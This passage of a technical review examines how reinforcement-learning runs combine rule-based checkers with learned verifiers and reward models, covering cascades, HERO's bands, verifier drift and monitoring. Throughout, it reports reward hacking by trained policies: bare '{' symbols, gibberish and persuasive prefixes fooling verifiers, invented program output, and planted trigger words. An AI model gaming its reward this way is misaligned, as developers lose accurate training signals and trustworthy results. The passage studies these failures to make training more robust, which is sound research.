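*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a simpler comparison, in which a model-based verifier replaces the rules entirely. It reports that a strong model-based verifier matters much more when the training answers are hard to check. Its results also suggest caution about specialized verifiers. On its verification benchmark, models fine-tuned for verification had agreement rates below 90%, mostly because they rejected too many correct answers, while the general-purpose Qwen3-4B reached 92.26%.

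### How a better verifier made a worse reward

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small verifier to improve the cascade. They had GPT-4o label a stronger model's answers to 1,000 math problems, collected the small verifier's judgements of the same answers, and trained it on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed test set, recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision from 0.68 to 0.73. These figures look low because the test set contained only answers that the checker had rejected, the only ones the verifier sees in a cascade.

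The improved verifier performed worse in training. Around iteration 450, the policy's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or long meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as correct.

The checker correctly rejected "{", but this did not help because the cascade sends every answer the checker rejects to the verifier. In the example above, all 50 wrong answers reach the verifier, and all of them can earn full reward if the policy finds a string that the verifier always accepts. The checker's near-perfect precision therefore protects the cascade only while the verifier is also precise.

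Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second math dataset and on general science. The table compares the checker alone with two cascades, one using their fine-tuned verifier and the other using general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another team trained for verification. The science scores come from a different benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

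| Training problems | Before training | Checker alone | Checker, then general-verifier | Checker, then Huang and colleagues' verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (math) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (math) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The math scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they overstate the final performance of any run that later collapsed. For example, the 55.6 in the last column belongs to a policy that had lost much of its ability by the end of training.

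Fine-tuning alone can't explain the failure, because General-verifier is also fine-tuned and its cascades improved on the checker in all three rows. To look for a better predictor, Huang and colleagues replaced the answers to 471 math problems with 13 kinds of nonsense or persuasion and counted how often each verifier accepted these replacements.

The attacks fooled almost every verifier that reasons in text before giving its verdict. Empty symbols fooled the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model 23.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 29.5% afterwards. For persuasive prefixes, such as a claim that the answer is known to be correct, the rate rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But for gibberish, one of the two tricks the policy discovered, it fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. These rates therefore don't explain well why the policy exploited the fine-tuned version and not the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues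 suspect their policy wasn't strong enough to find the ordinary model's weaknesses. If so, the 2.3-point gain from the ordinary model might disappear with a better policy or a longer run.

The most robust verifiers were two xVerify models, which output a verdict directly, without reasoning. The stronger one has 3 billion parameters, and none of the main types of attack fooled it more than 1.1% of the time. In a cascade, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy reached 21.7 on AIME 2024, against 20.4 with the ordinary model. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer verifiers of this kind. However, this one was also larger and more accurate than their own verifier, so the format of its verdict may not fully explain its results. The results they report also stop at step 550, about 100 steps after the other run went wrong.

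They found that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't predict a verifier's usefulness. Similarly, *AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper on training agents, warns that accuracy can hide the failures that matter most for training. Its reward system uses a narrower cascade, in which a language model judges an answer only when the rule-based check fails to run. An answer that the check reads and rejects stays rejected. This blocks the way "{" earned its reward, unless the policy learns to write answers that make the check fail to run. However, correct answers that the check reads but doesn't recognize also stay rejected.

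### Fusion: adding the two scores

A cascade still gives only 0 or 1, so it can't reward one wrong answer for coming closer than another. When every answer to a problem is wrong, GRPO learns nothing. Fusion is meant to fill this gap by adding the verifier's finer score to the checker's mark. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the simplest version is:

r = w × (checker's mark) + (1 − w) × (verifier's score)

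Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Meta with Qwen3-4B-Base in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They combined scores from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for math, and a rule-based checker, giving the checker's score a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Their own method is called HERO.

| Reward | Average on four easy-to-verify benchmarks | Score on a hard-to-verify benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
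| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, checker weighted 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, checker weighted 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, checker weighted 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best of the three sums of the two rewards barely beat the checker alone, and the other two did worse than the checker. Tao and colleagues argue that in a plain sum, noise from the reward model makes correct and incorrect answers harder to tell apart, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

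The scale of the scores may be part of the problem. Suppose the reward model gives two right answers 4 and 8 and a wrong answer 20. With 90% of the weight on the checker, the wrong answer still gets a higher total (2.0) than the right ones (1.3 and 1.7). Tao and colleagues don't mention rescaling the reward model's scores before adding them in this test. If they added raw scores, a weight of 0.9 would have given the checker much less than 90% of the influence. This wouldn't explain why 0.9 did worse than 0.5, but differences of 2 or 3 points between single settings could also be noise.

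The weight used to combine two rewards can be interpreted only when both have known scales. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a fusion reward that standardizes the verifier's scores within each group of 16 answers, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds them to the rewards for correctness and format with a weight of 0.1. Two standardized scores in a group of n answers can differ by at most √(2n), which is about 5.7 when n is 16, so the weighted verifier score can shift one answer relative to another by at most 0.57. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the verifier cannot raise a wrong answer above a correct one with the same format reward.

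### HERO's bands

HERO guarantees the same ordering in another way. It separates the answers that the checker accepts from those that it rejects, and rescales the reward model's scores within each set. If s is an answer's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in its set, then:

r = −α + 2α × (s − min) / (max − min), if the checker rejects the answer

r = (1 − β) + 2β × (s − min) / (max − min), if the checker accepts it

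Rejected answers get rewards between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. If α + β < 1, the two ranges can't overlap. Tao and colleagues set both parameters to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers and to 0.1 for the rest. The table applies the formula to the four answers above, with α and β set to 0.1, and compares the results with the sum that gives the checker a weight of 0.9. The advantages are computed as in standard GRPO.

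| Answer | Reward model's score | Reward from the sum | Advantage | Reward from HERO | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 4 | 1.3 | +0.07 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| 2, right | 8 | 1.7 | +0.59 | 1.1 | +1.18 |
| 3, wrong | 20 | 2.0 | +0.98 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| 4, wrong | 0 | 0.0 | −1.64 | −0.1 | −1.18 |

The bands limit the reward model's influence only when a group contains both accepted and rejected answers. If the checker rejects all four answers in a group and they score 20, 8, 4 and 0, their rewards run from −0.1 to 0.1. Standard GRPO then divides by their small standard deviation, which gives the answer that scored 20 an advantage of +1.60. On such prompts the reward model alone decides the direction of the update, and the narrow range of rewards doesn't weaken it. HERO is meant to extract a signal from groups where the checker provides none, but this also gives the reward model the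 most control on problems that the policy can't solve and on those whose answers the checker can't read.

Most of the benefit came from using the reward model to grade rejected answers. A version that did only this, giving every accepted answer the same reward, scored 61.4 on the easy-to-verify benchmarks and 68.4 on the hard-to-verify one. The checker rejects some correct answers because their format is unexpected, and a reward model that ranks these above wrong answers restores some of their credit. A 72-billion-parameter reward model did no better overall than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the method doesn't need a very accurate grader.

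HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores for its answers vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this weight raised the two scores from 60.8 to 62.0 and from 69.4 to 73.2. This is puzzling, because multiplying every reward in a group by the same number doesn't change GRPO's advantages if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The gain could be real if their implementation skips the division or applies the weight after it. Otherwise it is noise, and if noise can produce a 3.8-point difference, the other comparisons should be treated with caution too.

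### Where the reward model fails fastest

Tao and colleagues also trained on 2,000 problems with hard-to-verify answers, and on 2,000 split evenly between easy- and hard-to-verify ones. Each cell gives the average on the four easy-to-verify benchmarks, then the average on two hard-to-verify ones.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
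| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO led in every setting, but its lead was smallest on the hard-to-verify problems, where the checker's marks are least informative. The policy trained on those problems with the checker alone scored 47.4 on the easy benchmarks, slightly below the 48.2 it had before reinforcement learning. HERO also led in all three settings with a second, weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, usually by 2 to 5 points.

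When the reward model was used alone, without a checker, training collapsed on hard-to-verify problems and on the mixture. On hard-to-verify problems, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Over the same period, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20%, and it was close to zero by step 150. On the mixture, accuracy peaked at about 80% at step 100 and was near zero by step 150, while the reward kept rising. On easy-to-verify problems, training was stable, with accuracy of about 80%. The reward model has respectable scores in all three settings in the table above, so they probably come from checkpoints before the collapse.

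The reward model had been trained on problems with checkable answers, so the hard-to-verify ones may have been too unlike its training data. Another possible explanation is that some of the problems classed as hard to verify were simply difficult. Tao and colleagues sorted the problems by whether generated solutions passed a checker, and a solution can fail either because its format confuses the checker or because it is wrong. The policy would rarely have found right answers to the difficult problems, so exploiting the reward model would have been the easier way to earn reward.

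Either explanation is a problem for routing, which relies on a learned verifier for the tasks that no checker can grade. A stable curve on the math half of a routed run is therefore little evidence that the other half is training well. But this experiment used only math problems, and a reward model trained on human preferences might fail more slowly on letters or advice.

### Blends for open-ended tasks

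Some developers also combine several reward signals for open-ended tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes a system for general tasks that blends three kinds of reward so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Rule-based functions are precise but cover only what a fixed rule can express. Outcome reward models cover the rest, along with generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation. According to the report, the generative kind is harder to exploit, but its scores vary more.

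A fixed rule can also supplement a learned reward by correcting a known problem in the policy's behavior. When Gulhane and Indurthi's policy began to write shorter and shorter answers, they added a penalty for wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest right answer in the same group. The penalty raised the policy's score on the math benchmark MathVerse from 41.9 to 44.5, but lowered its score on another math benchmark, MATH-Vision, from 25.9 to 24.1.

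### Frozen verifiers

Gulhane and Indurthi, Huang and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues all keep the learned verifier fixed while the policy trains. StepFun trains its reward model on curated pairs of answers, and its account of the reward system doesn't mention updating that model alongside the policy. These studies show how to combine a checker with a verifier, but not how to stop a co-trained verifier from drifting. Training loops that do update the verifier on checked answers, such as Moonshot's for Kimi K2 and Hong and colleagues' in *Cooper*, add a separate training step for it.

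The way a system combines its rewards affects how easily a developer could add a step that corrects the verifier against known answers. In a routed run, the verifier never scores known-answer problems during normal training, so someone must run it on the math answers just to correct it. The problem is worse in a cascade, where the verifier sees only the answers that the checker rejected. Many of those rejections are mistaken, which is why Hong and colleagues avoided using them as training labels. Huang and colleagues had to use GPT-4o to find which rejected answers were right.

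Fusion also produces usable labels, because the checker and the verifier score the same answers. Any group with both accepted and rejected answers supplies right-wrong pairs, and in the example above the pair loss would lower the score of the wrong answer that got 20. HERO uses the checker's marks only to place the answers in their bands. Updating the reward model on the same marks would take little extra work, although the developer would have to deal with false rejections here too.

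## Does practice on checkable problems improve judgement of open-ended answers?

Moonshot intended the scores on Kimi K2's checkable tasks to make its critic better at judging tasks that no program can check. Much of the case for correcting a verifier with known answers depends on whether this improvement occurs, because a program can score math without a verifier.

There is some reason to think it does. Judging a proof and judging advice about a lease both require reading to the end, noticing when one sentence contradicts another, and ignoring any claims in the answer about its quality. Training that penalizes a verifier for approving confident but wrong proofs should strengthen these habits.

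Practice on checkable problems may not improve judgement of open-ended answers. A large model can easily tell a question about triangles from a request for a condolence letter, so training it to score math answers may change only how it scores math.

A toy verifier helps to show when a correction carries over. Let q be how sound an answer is and f how much it flatters the reader, and suppose the verifier's raw score is:

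s = a × q + b × f

A positive b is a bias, because flattery then raises the score. Under the pair loss, the slope of the loss with respect to b is:

−(1 − σ(s_right − s_wrong)) × (f_right − f_wrong)

If neither math solution flatters the reader, f_right − f_wrong is zero and so is the slope. The update then does not change b, however many math problems the run includes, and the policy can exploit the verifier by writing flattering letters. If wrong solutions flatter more than right ones, the slope is positive and training lowers b, which makes the verifier's scores for letters more accurate too.

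So known answers can remove a bias if the feature it rewards also appears in math answers and tends to accompany mistakes there. A preference for long or self-praising answers might meet that condition, but a preference for clichés about grief probably doesn't. The toy verifier uses the same b for every task, whereas a language model could learn to penalize flattery in math and keep rewarding it in letters.

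### One model that answers and scores

The experiment that developers most often could cite for the optimistic view is *URPO*, from the chip company Moore Threads. Its team trained a single model both to answer prompts and to score answers, using GRPO on three kinds of data:

- **Reasoning problems.** These are about 105,000 math problems and 14,000 coding problems. The model writes answers, and a rule-based check rewards them.
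- **Preference data.** Each example has a question and several answers whose ranking the team already had. The model writes a score for each answer, and its reward depends on how well the scores reproduce the ranking.
- **Open-ended instructions.** The model writes eight answers to a prompt, then reads all eight in a new prompt and scores them. Those scores become the rewards for the answers.

The reward on preference data is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

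τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the model scores them 8, 6 and 7. It correctly ranks A above B and A above C, but wrongly ranks C above B. The reward is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. It ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

The first 100 steps use only reasoning and preference data, so that the model learns to judge answers passably well before it sets any of its own rewards. The team then adds the open-ended prompts. They set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective limits policy drift.

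In this design, the checker's marks train only the answering role, and the rankings train the judging role. The experiment therefore tests whether solving checkable problems improves judgement. It does not test whether practice at judging math solutions improves it, as Moonshot hoped.

The team tried eight mixtures with Qwen2.5-7B-Base. AlpacaEval tests chat responses, with GPT-4o as the judge. The math average covers six benchmarks. RewardBench tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers, so random guessing would score about 50. A dash means the paper gives no score.

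| Preference : reasoning : instruction | AlpacaEval | Math average | RewardBench mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| Policy with a separate generative reward model | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 (the reward model) |
| 0:1:1 | – | – | 62.39 |
| 1:0:1 | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| 1:1:0 | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| 2:1:0 | – | – | 85.31 |
| 1:1:1 | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| 1:2:1 | 42.61 | 35.09 | – |
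| 2:1:1 | 42.86 | 34.87 | – |
| 3:1:1 | 42.11 | 35.77 | – |

The 1:1:0 mixture scored 85.15, which is 1.60 points more than the 83.55 of the separate reward model, trained on preference data alone. The team concludes that reasoning problems improve a judge. But the 1:0:1 mixture, which has no reasoning problems, scored 84.70, so 1.15 points of the gain don't depend on them. The remaining 0.45 could easily be noise.

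The RewardBench category scores make the team's explanation even less likely. Almost all of the advantage over the separate reward model comes from a set of harder chat comparisons, where the score rose from 63.82 to 73.68. On the reasoning questions, the 1:1:0 mixture scored 84.88, below the separate reward model's 86.84. If solving math had taught the model to check answers more carefully, the benefit should have been easiest to see on those questions.

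Preference data mattered far more. Without it, the mean was 62.39, only 5 points above the starting model, and the score on the hard chat comparisons was 48.90, no better than guessing. The team concludes that a model starting from scratch can't become a reliable judge from its own scores alone and needs human preference data to ground it, though the paper says elsewhere that its rankings come from human or AI preferences. The result is weak evidence about a critic like Kimi K2's, which learned from preference data before reinforcement learning began.

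The 1:1:0 mixture, which gave the model no open-ended prompts to practice on, produced one of the best judges in the study, but the model's AlpacaEval score fell about 10 points below the starting model's. Its good judgement of other models' answers didn't improve its own answers, even though the same weights do both jobs.

The paper's two best-known results, 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 on RewardBench, come from models trained on different mixtures. No mixture with all three kinds of data has a published RewardBench score. The closest evidence on whether self-scoring ruins the model's judgement is the 1:0:1 run, where the model scored its own open-ended answers and still scored 84.70 on RewardBench.

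That result is reassuring, but it leaves verifier drift mostly untested. RewardBench measures the verifier only once, at the end of the run, and on answers from other models. A verifier could stay accurate on those answers and still overrate what its own policy had begun to write. Every batch also included preference data, so the verifier kept receiving outside information about open-ended answers. To test the effect of known-answer problems alone, an experiment would have to remove the preference data after the warm-up and track the verifier for a long time.

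There is indirect evidence that the rewards stayed useful. The full method beat the separate reward model on AlpacaEval by 2.5 points with Qwen3-8B-Base and by 5.3 with a model built on Llama 3.1. GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, so its weaknesses as a judge affect these results too.

### Correctness judges outside math

Other studies test judges further from their training, and their results depend on how much the new task resembles the old one.

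The easiest kind of transfer is to another subject that still has reference answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter verifier that answers only 1 or 0. On two datasets from outside the verifier's own domains, training with it gave better results than training with a rule-based reward. But the verifier always compared an answer with a reference, which an open-ended task such as writing a condolence letter doesn't have.

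Transfer can fail within math. Tao and colleagues used a reward model that had learned from checkable problems, and policies trained against it collapsed on hard-to-verify ones.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports gains on math and chat from a language model that reasons before it gives a score. For its main judge, the team sampled answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter policy they planned to train, had a stronger model mark them right or wrong, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 18,774 of them, split evenly between the two labels. The resulting rewards beat an ordinary reward model and a rule-based checker. However, the recipe for open-ended tasks has the stronger model grade sample answers on a quality scale, so the gains on chat may not come from practice on math.

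*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested what reward models learn when their training data fit more than one explanation, using 69 changes between training and test data, such as moving from easy questions to hard ones. Reward models built on LLaMA performed very well even on the most extreme changes in subject and difficulty. But on examples designed to separate two explanations, the models often scored text that resembled the internet above text that followed the instruction. They also often failed when a prompt offered $100 for a wrong answer. Even with the best methods for correcting these failures, results were close to random or worse on 6 of 15 tests. A reward model can therefore do well on new subjects and harder questions while judging answers by a standard that nobody intended.

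### Judging writing

Writing is the hardest case for the view that practice on checkable problems improves judgement of open-ended answers, because judging writing may not depend on careful checking. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on 1,800 pairs of creative and persuasive texts in English and Chinese. Ordinary reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time and language models without special training 53.9%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The paper's explanation is that preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors, which helps little when neither text has any. More practice at finding errors in math would presumably not help either.

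The same study also offers some evidence that practice on checkable problems could help. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing did about 29 percentage points better than ordinary reward models. If the reasoning caused the improvement, math problems are a good way to practice it.

But *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of creative writing, found the opposite. Adding step-by-step reasoning to its trained judges lowered their accuracy to 72%, and the paper concludes that reasoning helps with math and code but adds noise to judgements of stories. The judges in the two studies differ in training as well as format, so something other than reasoning may explain the conflict. It would be unwise to assume that a habit of working through answers line by line helps a verifier judge fiction.

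Even a judge that does well on such a benchmark may be a poor source of reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that earlier work had shown the benefit of reasoning judges on fixed benchmarks such as RewardBench but had not systematically studied their use in policy training. It trained policies against different judges and had a stronger "gold-standard" judge assess the results. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce a good reasoning judge, which also needed to learn from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. This is a problem for correcting a verifier with known answers, because a checker gives only a verdict, without reasoning. It may be less serious for a verifier that already judges well and only needs to be kept from getting worse.

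### What happens to the policy

Researchers have measured transfer much more carefully for answering than for judging. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time with the same algorithm, changing only the prompts and the source of reward. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the AlpacaEval answers, and the reward model never changed.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
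|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Math prompts, rule-based checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Math prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on math with a checker raised chat scores, but training on chat raised them more than twice as much. Chat prompts raised the math score almost as much as math prompts did. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower chat scores but ranked the models in the same order. If skills transfer in verifiers as they do in policies, training a verifier on math alone would miss most of the possible improvement in judging open-ended answers. Verifiers may differ, though, since a judge and a writer learn different things from the same problem.

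Only the third row concerns judging. The reward model was trained on preferences, without reference answers, yet using it to reward math solutions worked nearly as well as checking them. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may already encode something about correctness. This is transfer from open-ended judgement to math, and known-answer training needs transfer in the other direction. The runs also lasted only 60 iterations.

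Rewarding the policy on known answers doesn't reliably undo damage from a learned judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes training against a judge that compares two responses and scores their helpfulness. The policy began to wrap short extracted answers in full sentences, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. On tasks that required an answer in English, the share written in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, because the model often copied the original text instead. Mixing verifiable rewards back in did not work. The team blames the pool of problems, which had too many that the model almost always solved or almost always missed. GRPO and pair-based corrections both fail on such problems, so this result tests the choice of problems more than the idea of mixing in verifiable rewards. The team left the judge-trained model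 out of its release.

### The monitoring problem

Suppose a verifier marks math solutions correctly 90% of the time at both the start and end of a run, but its agreement with a panel of people on which of two letters is better falls from 75% to 55%. A developer who tracks only math accuracy would miss the decline. Math accuracy is easy to measure exactly, but it covers only the part of the verifier that training keeps correcting.

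*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an older example of how bad the unmeasured part can get. It describes an agent that learned Atari games against a frozen reward model. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score plummeted. The researchers could see this because Atari games, unlike letters, have a score.

Known-answer problems are no longer a reliable test of a verifier once it has trained on them. A verifier that remembers which training problems are hard, the shortcut that Shi and Jin tried to block, can judge solutions correctly without reading them. Testing on held-back problems fixes this for math, provided the current policy writes the answers. But even a perfect score on held-back math problems doesn't show how well the verifier judges letters.

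An adequate test would have to take separate readings in both domains throughout the run:

| Reading | Known-answer problems | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | A checker, on problems that neither the policy nor the verifier trains on | People, or a strong judge that training never touches, on prompts outside the training set |
| Verifier's errors on the policy's newest answers | False positives and false negatives, counted separately | How often the verifier and the panel prefer the same answer to a prompt |
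| Verifier's errors on a fixed set of old answers | The same counts, repeated at each checkpoint | The same comparisons, repeated at each checkpoint |
| Known tricks | Acceptance of empty or self-praising answers | Length, flattery and confidence of the highest-scoring answers |

The open-ended column compares answers to the same prompt because GRPO responds only to differences within a group.

Interpreting the readings requires comparing a run that keeps the verifier frozen, one that updates it only on math marks, and one that updates it on fresh human comparisons of open-ended answers. If judgement carries over, the verifier updated on math should agree with the panel on letters for longer than the frozen one does. The run with human comparisons would show how much better the verifier updated on math could have done. None of the studies above makes this comparison with the policy training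 throughout.

Human comparisons are the main expense. With 500 comparisons per checkpoint and agreement near 75%, the standard error is about 2 points for each checkpoint and almost 3 for the difference between two. Detecting a 5-point decline therefore takes more than 500 comparisons per checkpoint, or many checkpoints in a row.

An easier version of the test could treat tasks that a program can check as if they were open-ended, an approach close to that of *Generalization Analogies*. The constraint-following prompts in *Soft-SVeRL* would be suitable. A developer could update the verifier on math alone, let it set the rewards for those prompts, and use the program that checks the constraints only to measure the results. Better judgement on these prompts wouldn't prove that the improvement carries over to letters, which differ more from math than counting bullet points does, but no improvement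 would be strong evidence that it doesn't.

### Checking one flaw at a time

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs much less transfer because it finds something checkable inside each open-ended answer. A generator, which is the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. A critic reads each answer and names one probable flaw, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside validator then tests that one claim, for example by looking it up in Wikipedia or running the program.

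If the flaw is real, the critic gets 1 point and the generator gets 0. If the answer survives, the generator gets the point. DPO then trains the generator to prefer answers that survived over those that failed, and the critic to prefer real flaws over false alarms.

The reason that one check can be enough is that an answer is fully correct only if it passes its hardest test. If R(c) is 1 when the answer meets criterion c and 0 otherwise, then:

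product of R(c) over all criteria = smallest R(c)

A critic that always found the criterion most likely to fail would make the other checks unnecessary. Suppose a biography has 20 claims, 3 of them false. Checking every claim takes 20 lookups, and checking one at random catches an error 15% of the time. A good critic picks a false claim to check first. The drawback is a coarse reward, because biographies with one error and with ten both get 0 once the critic finds one.

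Wu and colleagues used 120 people as biography subjects for training and 50 others for testing. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact (FactTune-FS) | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
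| *RLAC* | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

*RLAC* was the most accurate and used less than a fifth of the lookups needed to check every fact, though its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. Early in training, the share of correct facts fell from 0.653 to 0.641 because the critic was still poor at finding mistakes.

A further experiment, with the smaller Qwen3-4B, shows that the method depends on accurate verdicts from the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced those verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts finished at 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. Adapting the critic to the policy didn't help, because random verdicts gave it no information about which facts were correct.

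Freezing the critic gave a share of 0.825, slightly higher than the 0.817 with a critic that kept learning. But the policy trained with the frozen critic wrote less, with 17.77 correct facts per biography against 21.58. By the end, the validator cleared about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic questioned, compared with about 60% for the learning critic. Much of the rise in cleared facts came from the policy learning what the frozen critic tended to miss, so a rising share of cleared facts does not by itself show that the policy writes better.

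For code, the critic writes test cases. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, *RLAC* averaged 53.2 over a set of programming benchmarks, against 52.3 for ordinary training on test results and 50.8 for no training. The advantage over ordinary training was small, but *RLAC* used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. As the policy adapted, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for the critic that kept training stayed above 39%.

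All of these tasks have a validator, which is why the method works on them. Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to stories and scientific writing, where nobody can check all the criteria, but they haven't tested it there. In a condolence letter, a validator could catch a wrong name or an invented memory if the request contains the facts, but it couldn't determine whether the letter is warm or merely sentimental. Since the policy earns its reward only from claims the validator can test, training could make its letters more accurate but colder.

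## How much of the training must be checkable?

If a training run includes too few known-answer problems, the policy may keep exploiting the verifier, but if it includes too many, most of the training goes to math and code instead of the writing and advice it was meant to improve. Few experiments directly vary the share of known-answer problems. Those that come close suggest that which answers the developer checks, and when, matters just as much.

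### Four ways to count

Suppose, with made-up numbers, a run repeats a cycle of one update on 96 math problems and three updates on 32 letter-writing prompts each. The policy writes eight answers to every prompt. A math solution averages 1,500 tokens and a letter 300. The developer multiplies the math loss by 0.5.

| Counted by | Math | Letters | Math share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 96 | 96 | 50% |
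| Tokens written | 1,152,000 | 230,400 | 83% |
| Updates | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Loss weight | 0.5 | 3 | 14% |

Adam, a common optimizer, rescales each update and would cancel part of the last adjustment, so the math's real influence is probably above 14%.

When both kinds of task share a batch, the weight of each answer depends on how the algorithm averages the loss. *Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) averages it within each answer first, so a short letter counts as much as a long solution. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages it over all the tokens in the batch, which would give a math solution in the example five times the weight of a letter.

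The math share falls further when every answer to a problem gets the same mark, because the policy learns nothing from that problem. If this happens on 40% of the math problems, the policy learns from only about 58 of the 96, and math makes up 38% of the useful prompts instead of 50%. A published ratio therefore means little without its unit, and Moonshot gives no ratio for Kimi K2.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

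In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested how much checking a faulty verifier needs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps of 64 problems with four answers each. A program can mark every sum, so they could start with a perfect checker and plant one error in it at a time. The table shows how often a single attempt was right after training.

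| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers written in a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

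Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly slowed learning. The policy still ended near the level it would have reached with a perfect checker, because it could learn to avoid the format that the checker rejected. This worked even when the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then got better at arithmetic, while OLMo got past the language detector by repeating English words. Random rejections hurt OLMo more, and it finished at 80.0% when half of its right answers were rejected.

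Accepting near misses stopped the policy from improving. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all the rewards were equal.

The "python" error caused a collapse. The policy wrote something resembling Python code, rather than just adding the word to its usual solution, and then invented the program's output. It gave −33.054 for the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637.

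The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes well. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it finished worse. The one-sided error probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

### Conditional advantage

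"Certainly" and "python" earn the same false credit, so the difference must come from what else the policy does when it uses them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average advantage, computed from the true marks, of the answers that contain t

Suppose four answers have true marks of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which give them advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. A phrase has a conditional advantage of +1 if it appears only in the first and fourth answers, −1 if it appears only in the second and third, and 0 if it appears only in the first and second. A positive value means that the rewarded habit is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

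The team then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15% of the starting model's answers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
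| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
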